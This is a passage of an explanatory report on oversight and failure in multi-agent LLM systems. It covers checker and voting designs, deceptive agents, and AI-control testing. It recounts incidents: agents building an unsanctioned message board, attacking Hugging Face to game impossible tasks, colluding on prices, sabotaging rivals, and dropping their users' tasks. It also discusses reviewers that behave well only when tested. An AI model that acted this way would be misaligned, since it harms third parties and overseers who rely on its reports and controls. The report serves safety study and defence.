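With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, this is 6.6%. At most 3.3% of runs then deliver an undetected error. Prifti and colleagues assume that only a tenth of repairs fail, so at most another 4.7% of runs stop because an agent can't fix an error that the checkers found. If half of all repairs failed, as with the self-checking agents, that bound would rise to about 24%. The operator then has to decide whether to hold such work for a person or let it go ahead with a known fault.

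### How often checking is the weak point

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 records of multi-agent runs into 14 kinds. About 44% of the failures came from the design of the system, for example when an agent disobeyed its task description or repeated a step. About 32% arose between agents, for example when one ignored another's input or failed to ask for clarification. About 24% were failures to verify the work properly.

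Cemri and colleagues call the failures between agents "inter-agent misalignment", but these failures can happen without any agent having a hostile goal. The percentages are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often a typical pipeline fails. The agents also ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Many of the checkers were superficial. Adding a check that the result met the overall objective improved performance by 15.6%, which suggests that an operator should tell at least one checker what the whole pipeline is for.

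A checker needs to examine different things depending on where the error began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the origin of the error in 44 runs with what Cemri and colleagues call incorrect verification. Sixteen began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabricated fact, six with information corrupted as one agent handed it to another, four with an agent misreading what it observed, and two with defective original instructions. In many of these runs, checking the author's reasoning wouldn't have been enough, because the checker needed to know where a claimed fact came from, what state the system was really in, or what the user had asked for. In most pipelines, the checker therefore needs the original request and direct access to the evidence as well as the author's output.

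*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline whose later stages settled on a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

Cemri and colleagues based their taxonomy on systems whose agents share a workspace, so it fits some pipelines better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that three of the 14 kinds of failure, including lost conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps a private context. Separating the agents causes other failures, such as a group never discovering what one of its members can do.

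### Constraints that disappear between roles

Dividing work can also weaken ethical constraints that the same model respects when it works alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. In ten of the 12 tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal for a situation where a US agency had taken action against real companies. In another, a software team built a news recommender, and false stories attracted more views. In the last, a software team built a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

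Each result received a business score and an ethics score between 0 and 1. For the consultancy, a model graded the proposals against rules adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. For the software tasks, the ethics score depended on how much misinformation the recommender selected or how many sepsis cases the program missed. The table shows the group's average score minus the single agent's.

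| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With the later model, Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. It stayed the same in the news recommender task, although both single agents and groups recommended less misinformation than before. Better training of the individual model can therefore fix the group's behaviour on one task without closing the gap on another.

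In a blog post with the same title, Shen and colleagues describe a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. A single Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The group of agents proposed to find customers in low-income areas and offer them loans with automatic refinancing, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

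Refusals explain only part of the difference. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but about 78% of the consultancy gap remained when Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their origin also scored the groups lower than the single agents, at 0.38 against 0.72. The automated grader gave 0.42 and 0.85, so it probably exaggerated the gap somewhat.

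The researchers attribute the gap mainly to how the groups divided the work. A single agent saw the whole problem, but in a group, a manager split each task into parts, and any constraint the manager didn't write into a part tended to be lost. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those assigned to web searches or financial projections did their part without considering the purpose of the whole task.

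Objections were also missing from the final proposal. Agents that ignored ethics ignored emails from agents that raised concerns, and then stopped writing to them. Three refusals would have blocked the proposal in a committee that needs five of seven endorsements, but in the consultancy the other agents carried on without those that refused.

Reviewers in the software team often deferred to the author. In one run, an author asked its reviewer to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent assumes ethics is somebody else's responsibility, so adding a reviewer may make the author less careful. They report that simple fixes based on more review did not close the gap.

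The evidence for these mechanisms comes from reading transcripts, which can't show how much each contributes. The gap depends on the model. It was similar in groups running on Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, but not in groups running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format. Across 90 versions of the consultancy, changing its size or layout made little difference, so shortening the chain may not help much by itself.

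A fact can disappear as agents rewrite each other's accounts. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an informal simulation in which five agents with different jobs at a fictional company dealt with a customer's outage. The finance agent's note mentioned "release timing" but left out the company's decision to hold an approval. The engineering agent built on that note, and the operations agent built on engineering's, so the company's record no longer contained the cause. All five agents received decisive evidence in the fifth round, but none corrected the record. A single agent given the same scenario did not drift in this way. The group had stayed accurate in several other scenarios tried earlier, so the example does not show how often the failure occurs.

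An operator can guard against such losses by attaching the original request, its constraints and the supporting records to every handoff, so that no agent depends on a summary alone. For the access request, every agent would receive the isolation rule itself, including the agent whose only task is to describe the system. In the simulation, early attempts that gave every agent the same shared document did not produce the drift. However, the fifth round shows that agents can have the evidence and still not use it.

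### One deceptive agent in a layered group

A hostile agent can exploit the same dependence. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studies a design that combines a pipeline with small committees. Three agents answer a question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a final agent combines the second set into one reply.

On a test of general questions, the final model alone beat a reference model's answers 38.1% of the time, and the full group did so 49.2% of the time. When one agent in the middle layer, running on the group's largest model, argued for false conclusions, the group's win rate fell to 37.9%, no better than the final model alone. A deceptive agent running on a smaller model lowered the win rate by 4.5 to 7 percentage points, compared with about 11 for the largest model.

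The damage was worse when the final agent couldn't check anything. In a reading test, Wolf and colleagues gave each of the first six agents a different part of a passage and gave the final agent none of it. A group of honest agents answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. With one agent arguing for a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 44.3%, although the honest agents had been told the right answers. Leaving out the deceptive agent's reply raised accuracy by 45 points, even though this also removed that agent's part of the passage.

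The position of the deceptive agents also mattered. In a version where the first six agents could all read the whole passage, accuracy was 23% when the entire first layer was deceptive and 64% when the entire second layer was. Deceptive agents in the second layer read honest answers first, which made their arguments less misleading. When Wolf and colleagues hid those answers from them, deceptive agents closer to the end did more harm. An operator therefore can't protect such a group by checking only its last stage.

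The best defence in the reading test used software to sort the second layer's replies into two clusters by meaning and discard the smaller one. This restored accuracy to 82% and recovered the whole loss on the general questions. But it works only if the deceptive agent's reply falls in the smaller cluster. If two of the three agents make the same mistake, the software discards the correct answer, such as a warning from the only agent that noticed the missing connection.

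### A veto or a majority

Checkers can stop bad work only if their objections have a definite effect. The operator can let any single checker stop the work, or let the work proceed when most checkers approve. Suppose three checkers each catch 80% of defective outputs and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones. The table shows how the two rules perform when all three checkers work and when one of them has failed. The example assumes that the checkers err independently, except on the invisible defects in the second row.

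| Situation | Defects passed, veto | Defects passed, majority | Sound work blocked, veto | Sound work blocked, majority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent errors | 0.8% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| 15% of defects invisible to all three | 15.0% | 15.8% | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| One checker approves everything | 4.0% | 36.0% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| One checker rejects everything | 0% | 4.0% | 100% | 9.8% |

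A veto lets through far fewer defects than a majority vote when the checkers err independently, and it limits the harm from a checker that approves everything. But a shared blind spot removes most of this advantage, as it did for the seven reviewers. Using different kinds of checkers, such as a program that traces permissions and a model that reads the request, therefore helps more than a stricter rule. A veto also allows a single checker that rejects everything to halt the pipeline, whereas under majority rule the other two can overrule it.

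Prifti and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation of software checks. With three checkers that judged correctly only half the time, a rule requiring all three to approve passed 1.6% of bad work and refused 87.6% of good work. A majority rule passed 6.1% of bad work and refused 64.9% of good work. Unlike an ordinary majority rule, theirs lets a single checker stop the work by labelling a fault a "blocker", however the others vote.

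That exception explains the result of their test with hostile checkers. They simulated five checkers that were each right 70% of the time when honest. When two of the five approved everything, the majority rule passed 2.2% of bad work and unanimity passed less than 1%. When one checker reported a blocker every time, no good work passed under any rule.

Prifti and colleagues accept this because wrongful blocks, unlike wrongful approvals, are visible. The software records which checker stopped the work and why, so a person can decide what to do. This argument is good when blocks are rare, but with the error rates in the table, three working checkers would send one sound change in seven to a person, and a faulty one would send them all. A hostile checker could block sound changes to exhaust the people who review its objections.

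Their design reduces the burden by separating objections that an agent can fix from those it can't. A checker gives a warning for a repairable fault, and if too few checkers approve, the work goes back for a limited number of repairs. Objections that an agent can't fix, called blockers, go straight to a person, as do faults that remain after the last repair attempt. The operator can stop a new checker from issuing blockers until it has a track record. For the access request, a breach of the isolation rule should be a blocker, while an unclear description of the change could be a warning.

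Software has to enforce whichever rule the operator chooses, because agents that are only told to follow a procedure may skip it or, like those in the consultancy, leave out the member that objects. In Prifti and colleagues' design, software issues a single-use token once the required checks have passed, and the tool that carries out the work won't run without one. Like the reviewers' signatures, the token should be valid only for the exact version that the checkers saw.

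An experiment on 191 real software bugs tested whether running a check works better than describing it to the agents. All the agents used the same model. Some received only the bug report, some were also told to make the smallest change that would fix the bug, and some worked in a loop that checked for this and sent oversized changes back. The first two groups each fixed 50.3% of the bugs, and the third fixed 67.0%. A simple loop without tokens did about as well, so the gain came from the checking and repair. The tokens guarantee that no agent skips the check, but this test could not measure the benefit of that guarantee.

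With a much weaker model, the loop gave no significant improvement. On nearly half of the tasks, the agent used up all four repair attempts because the checker kept rejecting its changes.

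## When members take up a shared goal against the operator

Thresholds, vetoes and checkers depend on some members working for the operator. If enough members take up the same unwanted goal, the group can follow its protocol, reach agreement quickly and still act against the operator. Among the seven reviewers, five who share that goal can approve the access request, and three can block every change the operator wants.

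### Three routes to a shared goal

Members may share a goal from the start because training gave every copy the same disposition, as in the earlier probability model. A goal can also spread between agents through their messages, much as agents in the conformity experiments copied the majority they saw.

A shared environment can also produce the same goal in many agents at once. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives the example of a developer whose agents all work in one code repository. If something in the repository makes agents misbehave, they can all do so without contacting each other. A task that no agent can complete by permitted means could have the same effect.

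An operator could tell these routes apart by starting fresh copies under four conditions and counting how many take up the unwanted goal. The table shows the results to expect if only one route is active.

| Condition | Shared disposition | Spread between agents | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, ordinary task | High | Low | Low |
| Messages from misaligned agents, ordinary task | High | High | Low |
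| Alone, suspect task or files | High | Low | High |
| Messages and suspect task or files | High | High | High |

Real incidents often happen under the last condition, where all three routes predict the same result. The routes can also combine. For example, a mild disposition to cheat may appear only when a task is impossible and other agents are already cheating.

The order of events is a weaker clue. If the goal spreads between agents, they should take it up after reading messages from others that already have it. If the environment is responsible, they should change after encountering the same task or file, regardless of what they have read from each other. Putting a different model in the same conditions tests whether the disposition is specific to one model.

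### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. Each agent's task was to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

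These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them free use of its models for the analysis and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

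Many of the ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with one of these tasks posted the first request for help on the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve. On 11 July hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI's software would score their work. Over the next two days they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July.

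Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that did.

### How far the agents influenced each other

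The agents had similar dispositions. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that during training, agents occasionally improvised ways to communicate even without the official collaboration tool, and that training reinforced this. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, but new agents had built two more by 8 July. The agent that started the main board didn't know about the other, which was five hours older.

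The impossible tasks gave the agents a shared reason to look for help. Wijk and colleagues used software to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scoring and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers didn't check the labels in detail. Still, most of these agents apparently had a reason of their own to join.

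Participation also spread. Once one agent had shown that the attack worked, the share of the board's agents taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. Agents took orders from each other too. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had received assignments that led back to a single coordinator. One agent with most of its budget left agreed to end its run early, even though it would probably then fail its own task, after others urged it to sacrifice itself for an experiment.

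Agents in the same group came to use personal mailboxes by two routes, invention and copying. On 9 July an agent set up a mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. Others then began to use mailboxes, and the researchers found an agent that had clearly copied the practice after looking at another agent's mailbox.

The agents also spread a false belief about scoring. They had found a way to produce the expected answers within hours, but they thought the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version did not do. They took the idea from a published paper about ExploitGym and repeated it to newcomers, and it was their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. Other agents soon disproved wrong predictions about when their machines would restart, but the belief about scoring was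 much harder to test because an agent's run normally ended when it submitted an answer.

The speed of the change matters when choosing f. Suppose an operator had picked seven of the board's agents at random. The chance that at least five of them were taking part in the attack would have been 0.5% when 20% of all the agents were taking part, and 97% when 90% were. An operator who had estimated f from the agents' earlier behaviour would have been badly wrong within a day.

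We can't tell from the incident how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face if each had acted alone. To find out, someone would have to give the research model the same tasks without the board, but the outside investigators had no access to the model, which OpenAI says it has deactivated. The agents on the board were also a small, unusual subset of those OpenAI launched. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

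The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, which made the investigation less independent. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and one summary did not make clear that an obviously malicious act was malicious. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out. Anderson recommends that operators run a monitor on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family.

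### Agents that coordinated across test runs

A smaller incident followed at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Willison (2026) quotes its technical paper, which covers 122 runs of two cybersecurity challenges between 25 and 28 July. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Attempts against real people and organisations failed, and AISI knows of no harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* adds that the actions came from 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

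According to Anderson, some instances of Mythos 5 also coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. One pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

Testers usually treat separate runs as independent observations. If one run leaves messages or accounts that another can use, the second run no longer starts under the same conditions, and 122 runs provide less evidence than 122 independent trials would. The agents in these runs needed no channel inside AISI's systems, because they could reach each other over the public internet.

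The runs also shared conditions that could have caused similar behaviour without any contact. AISI says in its *Incident Report* that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled and internet access enabled. Out-Law reports that AISI also had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The rate of 10 runs in 122 is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

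### Collusion and conflict among copies

Anthropic's 2026 experiments with groups of Claude agents produced both collusion and open conflict. In one experiment, three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs competed as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. Stopping reviewers from exchanging messages may therefore not prevent collusion if they can see each other's actions.

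Copies can also harm everyone, including themselves, by making the same choice. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray, the agents adopted the same strategy and all betrayed each other at once. In another experiment, agents competing for limited computing capacity sent 2.4 million requests in one run, of which the system accepted 117. An operator who sees several reviewers take the same harmful action should look for a common cause before concluding that they planned it.

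Conflict arose when copies had different instructions. In one test, three copies each had to translate the same program into a different language. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although agents using Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace.

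These fights show that copies with identical weights don't always share a goal. The copies pursued their goals in similar ways, but the goals came from their instructions. Giving reviewers opposing tasks might therefore make collusion less likely, though the reviewers might sabotage each other.

Anthropic also tested how well agents judge what others tell them. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions based on reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable. In a route-choosing task, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62 as the lies became more frequent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85.

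In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, but individual members held other facts that should have changed the group's choice. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models 17–36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right. A group may likewise ignore a loyal reviewer that alone has evidence against the majority's plan.

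### When a group does not accept correction

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, for example by dropping a goal when its operator tells it to. Anderson cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who show that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when every member is.

Suppose, as an invented example, that seven agents share an unwanted goal and each will drop it if corrected by the operator. In every round, each agent also looks at the other six and adopts the goal most of them have, or keeps its own if they are evenly split. If the operator corrects three agents, each of those three sees four others with the old goal and two with the new one, so it returns to the old goal. The other four each see an even split and keep the old goal, so the correction is gone after one round.

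If the operator corrects four of the seven agents at once, those four keep the new goal and the other three adopt it. Testing each agent alone would show that it accepts correction, but not that the operator has to correct a majority at once or separate the agents first.

The agents on OpenAI's message board did accept correction from each other. One asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the plan. Some agents that noticed a problem reported it to the board instead of to a person, as if the board had the authority to deal with it.

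Agents can also override their operators by agreeing peacefully among themselves. In several of Anthropic's episodes with Mythos 5, the three translating agents ended their conflict by holding a contest to see which language made the program perform best, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had given them. In one case, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust.

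### Coordination without a lasting hidden goal

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently only trying to pass a test, whereas many accounts of dangerous AI concern a model that pursues one hidden goal across all its tasks. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that developers and outside evaluators underestimate misalignment that arises within a task because they overlook how strongly it is correlated across agents. When one agent goes wrong, others in the same situation are likely to do the same, so a large group can suddenly turn against their operator. Evidence that a model has no lasting hidden goal doesn't rule out such a shift.

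Anderson also expects hostile groups to become more ambitious. An agent with a large goal is more likely to get stuck working alone and recruit others, and the groups that survive attempts to remove them will tend to be the most persistent. He calls the evidence from the Hugging Face incident mixed, because the group never pursued a larger aim than passing its test. He notes that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents, found the risk easy to reduce at present.

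It is also unclear how much more a group can do than the same number of separate agents. Wijk and colleagues believe agents on the board reached some results that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone. In an experiment by Anthropic, 45 coordinating agents found about as many software flaws per unit of computation as agents working separately on the same code. However, the two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, partly because the coordinating agents chose for themselves where to look.

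In an August 2026 post, Redwood Research considered coordination that agents learn from subagent training less dangerous than coordination between agents with lasting hidden goals. Subagent training teaches agents to carry out parts of a task for a lead agent. One reason is that a developer can change the training that produced the habit, and another is that agents without a lasting hidden goal have less reason to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often discussed how to evade automated checks but seldom how to evade people. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its products could reduce the tendency to break into outside systems by a factor of more than 100.

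Anderson agrees with part of this. He considers coordinated agents with hidden goals more dangerous. He would worry less if subagent training explained most of the behaviour than if agents had learned to coordinate as a general way to earn rewards. OpenAI's findings suggest that both happened. OpenAI believes the habit began with the official collaboration tool, but unauthorised contact then helped agents earn rewards, and the more serious forms of that contact became much more common during training. A developer that changed only the subagent training might therefore leave part of the habit in place.

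Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that collusion among many diverse AI systems is fragile. If one defector can expose a plot, each additional member makes it riskier. Suppose each of n members would independently report the plot with probability r. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 5%, this is 30% for seven members and 97% for seventy.

The agents on OpenAI's board were far less likely to report anything. If about 1,300 agents decided independently and none alerted a person, r was probably below 0.23%, and a group of seven would have less than a 2% chance of including an agent that reports the plot. Some of the agents thought they had no way to reach a person, so a clear way to report might have raised r. The incident shows that large numbers alone don't make collusion fragile. But nearly all the agents ran on the same model, and the rest ran on another model from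 the same developer, so the incident provides little evidence about diverse groups.

In the cooperative games of Del Giudice and colleagues, groups of mixed model families usually succeeded when the families were hidden, so diversity alone doesn't prevent agents from working together. This is only indirect evidence about whether agents would take up a shared goal against their operator, because the researchers assigned the goals and no agent had a reason to refuse.

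Diversity also helps only if a refusal has some effect. The agent that judged the Hugging Face attack malicious stayed out of it, but the attack continued. If one of the seven reviewers refuses to join the other six, it can't stop an approval that needs five votes unless it can warn someone outside the group who will act.

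## Testing the group and checking its decisions from outside

To learn how far to trust a group, an operator has to give it requests with known answers and count its mistakes, because a record of votes can't show whether a decision was correct.

### Building the set of cases

The test cases should come from the work the group will do. The seven reviewers should be tested on permission requests with the same kinds of tickets, diagrams and policies that they will see in service. The set needs far more unsafe requests than ordinary traffic contains, and enough safe ones to measure how often the group wrongly blocks them.

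Each case needs a label that doesn't depend on the reviewers. He and Yu accept labels from programs that check a policy, from formal verification, and from people who record how they reached their verdict. Another language model is a poor source of labels because it may share the reviewers' mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected 84 errors that one judging model had made with high confidence. Three other models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when 121 repeats were expected.

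He and Yu wrote 500 changes for their prototype and labelled 310 safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 to set weights and thresholds and kept the other 400 for the final test. Their main results leave out the ambiguous cases, which lack the evidence needed for a verdict. An operator should score those cases separately to see whether the group recognises when it can't decide.

Every member then votes on every case, preferably several times, without seeing the other votes. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran a small Llama model 20 times on each prompt in a set. A single run disagreed with the majority of the 20 on about 7.5% of prompts, and the paper recommends at least three runs.

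The operator records which members endorsed each case, because separate error rates don't show how often the errors coincide. The cases that most members get wrong are worth examining. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, half of the mistakes on the items that all nine judges missed were false findings of a contradiction, although a contradiction was the right answer for only 16.5% of items. If one kind of mistake is this common, a clearer instruction may help more than adding another member.

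### How many cases are enough

Suppose a group wrongly approves a share p of unsafe requests. The chance that it gets through n independent unsafe cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, 300 cases would all go well only 4.9% of the time. An operator who sees no failure in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the number of clean cases needed is

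n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

which is roughly 3/p. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

Smaller tests can miss a rare failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model which gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts would get a perfect result on a 313-prompt benchmark 73% of the time. *RubricWorld* (2026) sensibly treats a bound on the failure rate as unsupported if the sample is too small to establish it even with no failures.

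Each failure raises the number of cases required. A bound of 1% on the failure rate requires 299 cases with no failures, 473 with one and 628 with two. The estimate also stays imprecise when failures are few. All 67 of Chen's models failed on the same 13 of 298 hard mathematics problems, so the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere from 2.3% to 7.3%.

The cases must also be independent. Three thousand variations on ten templates mostly test ten situations, and repeated runs of the same case aren't independent either. He and Yu report 0.3% unsafe approvals, with an interval from 0 to 0.8%, based on two failures in 600 trials. Those trials came from running 120 unsafe cases five times each. Even if all 600 had been independent, two failures would be compatible with a rate of about 1%, and 120 cases without any failure would only support an upper bound of 2.5%.

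### Estimating e and u

The same records provide e and u, the two numbers required for He and Yu's threshold conditions. The operator counts the wrong endorsements of each unsafe case to get e, and the unusable votes on each safe case to get u.

The operator then chooses an acceptable risk, such as 5%, and estimates e as the smallest number for which the test shows, with 95% confidence, that more than e members endorse the same unsafe request less than 5% of the time. The operator estimates u in the same way from the safe cases. A lower acceptable risk gives larger values of e and u, so the operator should state the risk with the estimates.

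He and Yu offer two ways to calculate the confidence limit. One is the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) method, which also produces the sample sizes above. The other, the bootstrap, draws thousands of new samples from the recorded cases and measures how much the result varies among them. The bootstrap can't account for a kind of failure that never occurred in the test, so the exact method is safer for rare events.

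### Chosen cases and hidden goals

All these bounds assume that future requests are drawn at random from the same source as the test cases. Suppose the group approves 1% of unsafe requests, and the approved ones all hide a permission inside a nested user group. An attacker who discovers this, perhaps by trying requests on the same public models, will submit only requests of that kind, and nearly all will pass.

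No random sample can rule this out, so the operator also has to search for bad cases deliberately. He and Yu suggest testing with poisoned evidence that every reviewer reads, ambiguous policies, shared prompt injections, corrupted search results and traps aimed at one model family. They also leave some entire types of cases out of the calibration to see how the group handles unfamiliar work. The operator should report the failure rate for each kind of attack, because an average can hide the one an attacker would choose.

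A misaligned reviewer can cause a different failure, because it has reason to vote correctly whenever it suspects a test. If it does so, 3,000 clean cases reveal nothing about how it will vote when it believes a request is real. Test requests are often recognisable because they use invented company names or lack the history of a real ticket. The operator can mix known unsafe requests into ordinary work and use software to block those changes however the group votes. This makes the tests harder to recognise, but the operator still can't prove that no reviewer recognised them. The operator therefore has to allow for such members when setting f.

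### Planting faulty members

An operator who claims that a group withstands two hostile members can test the claim by planting two. If votes are sealed, the test needs no new runs. The operator changes two reviewers' recorded votes to endorsements on every unsafe case, counts how many of those cases reach five endorsements, and repeats this for all 21 pairs. Removing two reviewers' votes from the safe cases shows how often two members could block good work by not voting.

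If the reviewers hold a discussion, the operator has to run it again with hostile agents, because honest reviewers may change their answers in response. The hostile agents should know the voting rule and any filter, unlike those in Anand and Pappas's experiment. The operator should also test the software by planting a member that signs two conflicting votes, reuses an old signature, answers late and falls silent.

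Planting three hostile members is also worthwhile, because f, the maximum number of hostile members, is only an assumption. If f is too low, a group that stalls is much safer than one that approves a harmful proposal.

He and Yu also resampled their recorded results to simulate weaker correlations. Their design's rate of unsafe approvals was 0.1% with no correlation, 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, and 2.6% at 0.75, compared with 8.4% at perfect correlation. A moderate error in estimating the correlation would therefore have done little harm in their prototype, but a large error would have been harmful.

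### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of models, prompts, tools, sources and policies, so the group needs retesting when any of them changes. Providers sometimes update a model without notice, so He and Yu propose running a small set of known cases continually. A small set reliably catches only large changes. With 50 unsafe cases, the operator would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one joint failure if the failure rate had risen to 10%, but only a 64% chance if it had risen to 2%.

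He and Yu also propose that every result expire after 30 days, even if nothing is known to have changed, and that renewal require new cases. They report no measurements of how quickly error rates drift to support the 30-day limit. A group that uses fixed model versions and does steady work might need retesting less often.

After expiry, they would either raise the threshold to N − f or send requests to a person. With seven reviewers and f = 2, the threshold is already N − f = 5, so only sending requests to a person adds protection.

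### What outside checks can settle

Testing estimates how often the group errs, while an outside check can catch an error in the request at hand.

| Check | What it can settle | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable test | Whether a change breaks a rule in the situations the program examines | Low per run, once someone has written it | Misses whatever it doesn't examine |
| Formal proof | Whether a rule holds in every situation the mathematical model covers | High preparation by specialists | The model may omit part of the real system |
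| Records the agents can't alter | What each agent saw, did and signed | Storage and secure logging | Doesn't show whether a judgement was right |
| Human decision | Purpose, acceptable risk and ambiguous cases | Minutes or hours per request | People tire and may approve carelessly |
| Audit of reasoning | Which of several conflicting arguments has better support | A few more model calls | Has nothing to compare when all members agree |

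An executable test is decisive only for the rule it covers. In He and Yu's prototype test, fixed rules blocked just 2.1% of safe changes but let through 34.7% of unsafe ones, nearly twice as many as a single agent did when checking its own proposal. The rules checked the formal request but not the circumstances that made it dangerous.

Proof is most valuable when failures must be extremely rare. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free runs. If a proof covers most situations, testing only has to cover the rest.

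Records help only if software outside the agents' control writes them. He and Yu's design keeps a signed log of what the proposing agent observed and which tools it used, so an investigator can later see if the agent relied on, for example, an outdated diagram. The log would also preserve a false reading from a faulty source.

The case for human review rests on limited evidence. He and Yu's panels of seven took a median of 4.12 seconds and cost about two cents per request. They compare this with a median of 12 minutes for a human queue, but they assumed that figure and did not measure how accurately people decide. Their results therefore can't show whether a person would catch the errors the panels missed.

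### Auditing the members' reasoning

In a February 2026 study, Yang and colleagues had three agents answer each question, then used a separate model to audit their reasoning. Software divided the reasoning into steps and merged steps that meant the same thing, producing a tree that branches where the agents' reasoning diverges. At each fork, the auditing model was given the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, and chose the branch with the better-supported reasoning. The researchers had trained it on questions with known answers so that it wouldn't simply follow the larger group of agents.

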